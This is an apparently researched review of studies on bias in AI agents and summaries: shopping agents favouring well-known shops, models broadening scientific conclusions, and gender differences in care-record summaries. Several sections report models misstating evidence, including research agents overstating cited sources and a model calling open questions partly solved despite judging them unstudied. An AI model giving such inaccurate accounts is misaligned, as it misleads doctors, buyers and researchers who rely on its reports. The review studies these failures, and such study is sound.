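The difference was positive for all 12 models and all three types of request. It was not statistically significant in three cases, all involving places to stay, including the 2.5-point difference for Llama 4 Scout.

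The size of the effect depends on the set-up. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, whereas an agent choosing from a full list can select both items. The swap is strong evidence that the address affects the choice, but the test with hidden sources gives a better idea of how much it matters in a search.

### How training can create the preference

Sources whose results met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for papers. If the training data contained a similar pattern, models could have learned to treat the source as a sign of a good match. They would then favour an item from that source over another that matches the request equally well.

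To see whether training can have this effect, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of real products. The better product in each pair met exactly one more requirement, and this alone determined the right answer. Each product was labelled with the name of an invented shop, such as Kelto or Varnis. The better product came from Kelto in 80% of pairs in one version of the training data, 50% in another and 20% in a third.

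The models then chose between products that met the same requirements. The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon instead of the invented shop, and with eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as its rival.

| How often the shop had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen between equal products | Amazon chosen between equal products |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
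| 50% of pairs | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

Training the models to pick better products also taught them to favour an unfamiliar shop. They did not choose that shop every time, so they were not relying on the shop alone. Balanced training removed nearly all of the existing preference for Amazon. The logic is the same as in the position experiments by Ma, Wang and colleagues.

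The experiment shows that this kind of training can create a source preference, but not that it created the preferences of the 12 agents, whose training data are mostly unknown. Exposure alone can also affect a model's choices. Blankenstein and colleagues kept training a Qwen model on text filled with descriptions of one of five interchangeable software tools. The model had chosen that tool 0.6% of the time, and afterwards it chose it about 12% of the time. An even share would be 20%, so exposure explains only part of such preferences.

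A model may develop a preference without examples that name the source. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and then to recommend one. The most commonly recommended brand differed from the most commonly named one in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but recommended Brooks. Parikh then asked versions of three open models from successive training stages to choose from the same short list. DPO increased the share of choices favouring the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one by 11 to 24 points.

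Yet the training data hardly mentioned these brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one of the models, Parikh found only three relevant cases in which the better answer named the recommended brand. The preferences may come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o had judged the answers for one of the three models, and training on those judgments with DPO moved that model's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. Developers who balance how often their training data names each shop might therefore still pass on a judge's preferences.

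These preferences matter even when an assistant can search the web, because it may not search. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it for a recommendation in each of the 42 categories, it answered every time without searching.

### Filling in a missing price

An agent can also use the source to infer information that a search result lacks. Song and colleagues told their agents to leave any price limit out of the search query, so an agent had to check prices in the results, but many excerpts did not give one. In the search for Star Wars clothing, neither of two results stated a price. The agent chose the one from Walmart over the one from eBay and gave "typical Walmart pricing" as a reason, so in this case its stated reasoning included the source.

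The researchers tested this explanation on pairs of matched products, one from a preferred shop and one from a less preferred shop. In one version, they added the same suitable price to both listings. In another, they told the agent that a product's web address "has no relation whatsoever" to its price. In a third, they told it that the less preferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred shop.

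| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address says nothing about price | Told the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in all five models. For Tulu 3 8B, it removed about three quarters of the excess over an even split, which suggests that guesses about price caused much of that model's preference. Qwen3.5-27B's preference fell by only 2.8 points.

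A small drop from such a high starting point is hard to interpret, because a strong preference can weaken considerably before the choices change. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed this with sales phrases such as "Recommended by audio experts". They raised the price of the product with the phrase until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six combinations of phrase and test condition each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method could measure how much extra an agent would let its user pay to buy from Walmart.

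The general instruction changed almost nothing, much like the instructions to disregard outlets' reputations in the news experiments. Allouah and colleagues had a similar result when they told shopping agents to ignore a product's position on the page. Telling the agent that the other shop was cheap worked better, perhaps because this replaced the agent's own assumption about the missing price. It is still a poor remedy, because the developer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids, and the statement may be false.

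Finding the actual price would be better, since the agent could then check it against the user's limit. If the price can't be found, developers could take the final choice away from the model. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list every tool that could do a task, then picked one at random. Almost all the listed tools were suitable, though the model missed about 11% of the suitable ones. A random pick makes sense for tools that do the same job, but two shops that sell the same shirt may differ in ways that matter to the buyer.

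### What a list of requirements leaves out

Users care about returns, delivery times and the risk of a fake product, but few requests or excerpts mention these, so two items can meet the same stated requirements and one can still be better than the other. People also judge these things by a shop's name. *Consumer Decision-making at an Internet Shopbot* (Smith and Brynjolfsson, 2001) studied 20,268 users of a website that compared book prices at 33 online retailers. The three best-known retailers could charge $1.72 more than lesser-known ones for the same book and still compete equally. The researchers concluded that buyers treated a familiar name as a sign of reliability in matters such as shipping.

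An agent that prefers Walmart to an unknown shop may be making the same reasonable judgement. Song and colleagues did not measure how reliable the sites were, so their study cannot settle this. Their evidence of a fault is strongest where the agent's reason can be checked. If an agent chooses a shop because it expects a low price, but still chooses it when both listings show the same price, price does not justify the choice.

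The matching also depends on the model that judged the requirements. On a sample of 850 results, the model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.67 to 0.72 respectively. Because agreement was imperfect, some matched pairs will have contained items that were not really equal.

Most of the 12 models were small or cheap. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, low-cost model in a series whose flagship is Sol. The available evidence does not show whether flagship models have weaker preferences. Larger models were less biased when choosing software tools, but in Khan and colleagues' tests they had stronger preferences among news outlets and shops.

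The search results were real, but the agents were not products in use. A commercial agent might open a page to check the price, and it might not have access to the same shops. Amazon supplied 12% of the product results, but it blocks outside agents from its site, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026). Most people also do not let an agent buy for them. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. A person who makes the final purchase can reject the agent's recommendation, but they can only choose a product they know about, and the agent may have left a better one off its list.

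## Summaries of research that drop limits and change the framing

A summary can report a study's main finding correctly and still claim more than the study did, by leaving out who took part, how long the study lasted or what the treatment was compared with. To measure how often models do this, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked whether the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models were broader than those in the originals. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The 100 full articles were all medical, and each had an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for doctors.

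### Three kinds of broader claim

The researchers looked for three features in the conclusions of each text. The first is a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity such as "many" or "75%". "Three quarters of the patients improved" becomes a generic if a summary turns it into "patients improve". The others are the present tense itself and a recommendation to act. These are examples from the study:

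| Shift | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | "exposure to disinformation had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | "exposure to climate disinformation significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| From past to present tense | "caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" | "caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions" |
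| From description to recommendation | "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | "Mediterranean diet should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

In the first row, the summary turns a finding about the people in one experiment into a claim about people in general. The last row shows how small the difference can be, since the original already comes close to a recommendation.

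A text with at least one of these features counted as broad, even if it also contained a hedge such as "may". Two experts coded the texts. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, applied the same rules to 100 of them, and the agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

### How the counts become a rate

ChatGPT-4o summarised the 100 medical abstracts with a simple request for a summary. Of the abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee take the difference, 45 out of 100, as the model's overall rate of overgeneralisation. Their other counts fill in the rest:

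| | Summary broad | Summary restrained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract broad | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Abstract restrained | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 100 abstracts, 20 were already broad, so the model could have broadened at most 80. It broadened 48 of those 80 (60%) and narrowed 3 abstracts, for a net of 45 broadened.

The researchers also tried two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the overall rates for the medical abstracts:

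| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The study's headline range of 26% to 73% covers the first three models across all the prompts. Four other models received only the simple prompt: Llama 2 scored 31%, ChatGPT-4.5 21%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20% and Claude 2 slightly below zero. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7's rate was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's. They list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did differ significantly, although its p-value of 0.047 is above their corrected threshold of 0.025.

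On the full articles, the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries were broad, 76% of the models' would be. The odds ratio varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, when accessed through its API, to 29 for DeepSeek. The researchers did not test Claude on full articles.

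### Why accuracy prompts and temperature gave mixed results

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 11% to 4%. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, though it raised the rate for some models and lowered it for Llama 3.3.

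Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have made inaccuracy more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. A simpler possibility is that the prompt did not mention tense or scope, so the model had no instruction indicating that "reduces" might be less accurate than "reduced".

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1 ÷ T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "reduced" a probability of 60% and "reduces" 40%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 64% and 36%. At 0, the model always writes "reduced". In the study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

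Setting the temperature to 0 is not a reliable fix, however. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 and four newer models rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports, then compared how certain the originals and the rewrites sounded. A temperature of 0 increased the changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two results could both be right, because a temperature of 0 makes the model choose whichever wording was already most likely. If "reduces" had started with a 60% probability, the model would write it every time at a temperature of 0.

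### When is a broader claim a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified. "Smoking causes lung cancer", for example, is a generic in the present tense, and it is true. They assessed whether summaries were faithful to the original papers and did not judge whether the papers' own claims were justified. They argue that if a user asks only for a summary, the model should not extend the conclusion, even if the extension is correct.

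The score depends heavily on verb tense. Every generic is by definition also a present-tense claim. The study breaks down the changes by type for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that moved from past to present tense.

The rate at which models broaden conclusions also depends on the type of journal. Only 20 of the medical abstracts contained broad conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. GPT-4 Turbo's rate with the simple prompt was 30% on the medical abstracts and 3% on the science abstracts, most of which were already broad. The high rates for the newer models all come from medicine, where leading journals usually report results in the past tense.

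In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study detects where summaries depart from the most cautious part of a paper but doesn't show which departures are unreasonable. Authors routinely generalise in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to interpret the findings to some extent. This is a fair objection to treating every change of tense as an exaggeration, but it is weaker when the summary also drops a dose or a time limit, because readers then can't judge how far the interpretation goes.

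Abstracts can also overstate results. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a study that found favourable spin in about 60% of the abstracts of clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. A summary that repeated the spin would count as accurate in Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

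The wording has a modest effect on readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and two chatbots, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 lower than the generics on average, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. Laypeople also read the generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a scientist may not notice when a summary gives a patient the wrong impression.

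### What a doctor would miss

One trial in the 2025 study tested the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to its abstract, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

A doctor who read only that sentence would not know that the evidence covered six months, that the trial compared the drug with a placebo rather than another drug, or that patients should not expect to lose weight. The abstract's conclusion also did not call the drug safe. The doctor might still be right to prescribe it, but could not tell from the summary whether the trial's findings applied to a particular patient.

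*Caught in the Web of Words* cites research showing that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than the full article. It also describes an experiment in which expert readers of cancer abstracts were more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial when the abstract contained spin, even though the main result was not significant. People wrote those abstracts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI summaries.

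Summaries of clinical notes can lose the same kind of caution. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents and the words that showed how certain each one was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then summarised the documents for the next clinician, keeping only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those they kept, 38% to 42% lost the qualifying words and became definite statements. A doctor who reads a possible diagnosis as definite could begin treatment instead of ordering another scan.

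These rates are approximate because a program extracted the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. About a third of the findings were plain negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so not every lost phrase expressed doubt.

### Changes of tone

A summary can also keep the scope of a text but change its tone. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) examines this in four small or older models, which summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed.

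| Model | Reviews with changed tone | Interviews with changed tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Most of the changes were to or from neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which accounts for 21.2 of Phi-3's 34.5 points. A buyer who read only those summaries would get a less favourable impression of the products than the reviewers gave. Complete reversals were rare. In the interviews, positive texts with negative summaries made up no more than 0.1% of all the texts for any model.

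A summary can be labelled differently from the original text without being misleading. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it in disappointment. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Yet the summary mentions both the praise and the complaints, and the customer did send the tablet back. Some of the measured changes may therefore come from the labelling rather than the summaries. The researchers did not test whether the changes affected readers' decisions, and none of the texts were scientific.

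Telling Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment made little difference. The rate for reviews went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the rate for interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%. Reducing the probability of negative words as the model wrote brought the rate for reviews down to 13.6%. But it also raised the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%.

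### Has the pattern held in newer models?

Tests of newer models have measured related changes, such as changes in certainty, so the rates they found cannot be compared directly with those from 2025. Grawitch tried the original three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same broadening. As Grawitch says, a check on one article is only an anecdote. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a similarly reassuring result for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, but the models summarised only one medical consensus, on knee rehabilitation.

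Belem and colleagues provide broader evidence. They gave models 397 scientific findings, each one sentence long, to rewrite in the style of a *New York Times* report. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original, in both orders and without knowing which was which, and decided which sounded more certain. Its verdicts matched the average view of a group of human judges better than a typical member of the group did. These are the results for the largest model tested from each company:

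| Model | More certain than the original | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, so newer models do not all shift claims in the same direction. The news style explains some of the changes, but real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. When five smaller models worked on whole abstracts, they strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. The method for matching claims in those longer texts has been checked less against human judgement.

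Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after one round. After five rounds, each starting from the model's previous version, 40% had become more certain. A hospital that summarises earlier summaries could therefore gradually lose a radiologist's doubts without any single step looking like a serious error.

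*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested a more demanding task, in which AI systems search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion against all the evidence, from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). One conclusion that scored 5 was that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on uneven data, although the sources showed that the method's performance still fell as the data became more uneven. The table covers the largest of the four sets of questions.

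| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

A score of 3 marks a material overstatement. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more in a sample, so the true rates of overstatement may be lower. Still, both Claude models overstated more conclusions than the GPT models did, which is a reason not to rely on the 2025 advice to prefer Claude.

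Overstatement can also make earlier research sound more complete than it is. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models could not see. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. In the rest, it usually described related papers as having done most of the research. Across 22 models given the same papers, more capable models judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

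The models of 2026 therefore still tend to claim too much, but whether they overstate or understate findings, and by how much, depends on the model and the task.

### Instructions that name what to keep

Instructions worked better in some of the newer studies than in Peters and Chin-Yee's, perhaps because they were more specific. Du and colleagues told models to add no new interpretations and to keep uncertain statements uncertain. In summaries for clinicians, the share of retained findings that became definite fell from 38–42% to 24–29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time when asked directly, so a failure to understand the qualifying words doesn't fully explain the problem.

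Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: keep the meaning, do not invent anything, and keep the same level of certainty. With all three, the share of news-style rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The first two reduced the changes, but rewrites still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Increases and decreases became roughly equal only with the third. A model can therefore show no average bias in either direction and still misstate the certainty of many individual findings.

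An instruction also can't restore a limit that the model never read. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest. The researchers gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both:

| Material overstatements | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
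| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Combining the two changes worked much better than making either one alone. The new reports were longer, and their main conclusions often stayed the same but now included the missing conditions.

Zyskind found that telling models to state their judgement first raised the share of answers that clearly called an open question open only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly solved. Zyskind then had each model check the cited papers separately, and put its judgement and the results into a fixed template so that the model no longer chose the final wording. This raised the share to 92%. The models already had most of the information they needed to correct themselves, since in separate checks they rejected 31 of the 34 false claims they had made about how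 closely a cited paper matched one of the 40 questions.

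## Care records of men and women

Writing "health needs" instead of naming a diagnosis may do little harm in a single summary, but if a model does this more often for women than for men, two people with the same needs could look different to whoever decides on their care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for this pattern in the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. Four models summarised a male and a female version of each record.

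The test applies a standard called *counterfactual fairness*. A model treats a person fairly in this sense if changing a protected attribute, such as gender, would leave the probability of every possible output the same:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the person's gender, a is its actual value, and a′ is the other gender. X is everything else about the person, Ŷ(a) is the model's output when the gender is a, and y is any particular output. The definition suits outputs that are easy to compare, such as an insurance premium. But two summaries rarely match word for word, even when a model summarises the same text twice, so Rickman compared tone, topics and words across thousands of them.

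### How one record became two

The council's files contained notes on 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used social workers' answers to one question in the needs assessment, which asks for a pen portrait of the person's needs. There were 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words. Rickman removed duplicates and portraits over 500 words, which were too long for the available computer memory. Rickman also removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence or a sex-specific condition, such as a past mastectomy, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation.

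Llama 3 then corrected the typing and spelling errors in each portrait, and rewrote the corrected copy about a person of the other gender. Without the first step, only the rewritten version would have had its errors corrected, so the pair would have differed in more than gender. A program split both versions into sentences and counted the words in each. Rickman kept a pair only if the counts matched, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

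Two of the models, Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), came out in 2024. The other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model summarised both versions once under each of five length limits, from 50 to 300 tokens, and once with no limit. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. The study used real data but did not test the models inside a product.

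### A measuring tool with its own bias

Rickman first compared sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. Programs can score this automatically, but their scores might depend on the gender of the person described. Rickman therefore tested three programs on the original pairs before analysing any summaries. Both versions of a record describe the same needs, so a suitable program should score them about equally.

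Two of the tools, SiEBERT and Regard, scored the male and female versions alike. The third, built on a model called DistilBERT, scored the male versions as more negative. The difference was about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an appendix to the working paper, Rickman (2025). This was tiny but far too consistent to be chance, and Rickman rejected the tool. Gemma's summaries were later found to be 0.0069 more negative for men than for women on Regard's scale, which also runs from 0 to 1. The rejected tool could have produced a gap of similar size even for a model that treated men and women alike.

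SiEBERT also rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women, by 0.042. To check whether a few unusual records had caused Gemma's results, Rickman redrew the records at random 1,000 times. The difference between men and women stayed significant at the 5% level in every sample on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on either tool. BART's differences were in opposite directions on the two tools.

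However, sentiment is weak evidence of what had changed. The two tools' scores had a correlation of only 0.09, and neither tool was trained on care records. A summary can also sound more negative because it describes more of a person's illnesses, which may help that person get care.

### Different facts and different words

Rickman distinguishes two kinds of difference. *Inclusion bias* means that summaries of men and women contain different facts. *Linguistic bias* means that they describe the same facts in different words. The first is a matter of omission and the second of framing. These extracts come from Gemma's summaries of the same records:

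| Kind of difference | About the man | About the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| Facts | "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| Facts | "currently underweight" | "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |
| Words | "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
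| Words | "a disabled individual" | "a wheelchair user" |

The first two pairs matter most because a care manager who reads about a broken neck bone or delirium has a reason to act quickly, while "healthcare needs" could describe almost anyone in the files. The last pair is less clearly unfair to the woman, since "wheelchair user" is more specific than "disabled".

Some pairs of summaries show both kinds of difference. Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the female version read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Based on these summaries, a council might reasonably put the man ahead of the woman on a waiting list, though the two records differ only in gender.

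The older models' summaries of men and women differed mostly in the facts they included. BART used almost identical words for both genders when summarising a person who rejected help, but added only for the woman that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". For a person with dementia, it wrote that the man enjoyed singing and had made new friends, but that the woman needed support to prevent wandering.

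### How large the differences were

Rickman measured inclusion bias across all the summaries by listing terms for four themes and counting how often each model used them. Every term appeared equally often in the male and female inputs.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
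| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms and 8.1% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, it used an average of 4.1 physical-health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. Most readers would not notice this difference, which amounts to one extra term in every five or six summaries.

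If each term counts as a separate observation, a gap this large is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The formula from McNemar's test gives 674² ÷ 29,456 = 15.4, a value that chance would reach less than 0.01% of the time. But one record can supply the same term at all six length settings, so the terms are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

For individual words, Rickman used a stricter rule. A word counted as different only if its overall totals differed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a second analysis, which compared counts within each record, agreed. By this rule, 34 words differed in Gemma's summaries, 21 in BART's, two in T5's and none in Llama 3's. These are some of Gemma's:

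| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| ability | 445 | 306 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The relative gaps are much larger here, at 35% for "unable" and 59% for "complex". Both "able" and "unable" appear more often for men, which suggests that Gemma described more directly what men could and could not do, rather than simply describing them as less capable. For women, it tended to write that an illness affected their "ability" or that they managed "despite" it.

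The largest difference in the table is in how the summaries begin. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's version began "Mr Smith has care needs". The woman's opening uses words that could have described a condition, which might explain part of the gap in health terms, but Rickman did not test this. The gender difference in sentiment, at least, did not depend on the length limit.

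Not every model showed Gemma's pattern. BART used forms of "disable" 18 times for women and never for men, the reverse of Gemma's preference. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in sentiment, themes or words, so a model of the same generation and similar size can pass the tests that Gemma failed. However, Llama 3 had also prepared all the texts, and the study did not check whether this made it easier for Llama 3 to summarise them evenly. Rickman also mentions work that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

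The evidence of bias is in the totals, because no single pair in these tables proves anything. The models ran with their usual random settings, so two summaries of the same version could also have differed, and the published extracts illustrate the differences rather than show the typical pair. Rickman found the same main patterns with about 400 invented case notes, which makes it less likely that they were a fluke of one council's records.

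The totals can also hide individual remarks that matter to the person described. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is not a significant difference, but Rickman points out that one such remark could affect how a care worker sees the woman it describes.

### Were the missing details left out or invented?

If a man's summary mentions delirium and the woman's does not, the model may have left it out of hers or made it up for his. Rickman checked this by searching the original records and the summaries for 54 medical terms. The 29,616 summaries gave 1,599,264 combinations of summary and term, and the four models invented a diagnosis in 18 of them, 11 for women and 7 for men.

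Invented diagnoses are therefore far too rare to explain the differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women. When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, it was almost always in the record, and the woman's summary omitted it.

Rickman's search covered diagnoses but not the words around them. In the San Diego hospital evaluation, Kahl and colleagues describe a summary that changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". A search like Rickman's would not have caught this error, because the diagnosis itself was in the notes. Rickman's search also doesn't show whether the records supported calling one person's history "complex" or another person "independent".

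### Life stories and diagnoses

Two studies from 2026 tested slightly newer models, though none is current. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Because the interviews are confidential, the researchers ran three small open models on their own computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

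Most of the comparisons were between different people. The researchers measured how far each summary departed in meaning and emotional tone from the interview it summarised, then compared the averages for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Qwen's summaries of Black men departed furthest in meaning. This could reflect how the models handle different styles of speech as well as race, since the researchers did not give them the same story with a different speaker.

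One part of the study was a paired test. The models listed each speaker's core values twice, once from the interview alone and once with an added sentence stating the speaker's race and gender. The change for each value is

Shift = share of interviews with the value when the prompt states the identity − share when it does not

When the identity was stated, Llama 3.1 listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models listed self-awareness or growth less often for Black men. The interview was the same each time, so the added sentence appears to have changed which values the models listed. The researchers used a 95% confidence level, and with 20 values and four groups, several of the 80 comparisons for each model could show a shift by chance. The result for Black men is firmer because it recurs in all three models.

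Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They gave Llama 3.1 an average of 3.54 out of 4 for accuracy on women's stories and 2.71 on men's. They found more gender stereotypes in the summaries of men. Eight interviews are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results are a reason not to assume that the summaries are always worse for women.

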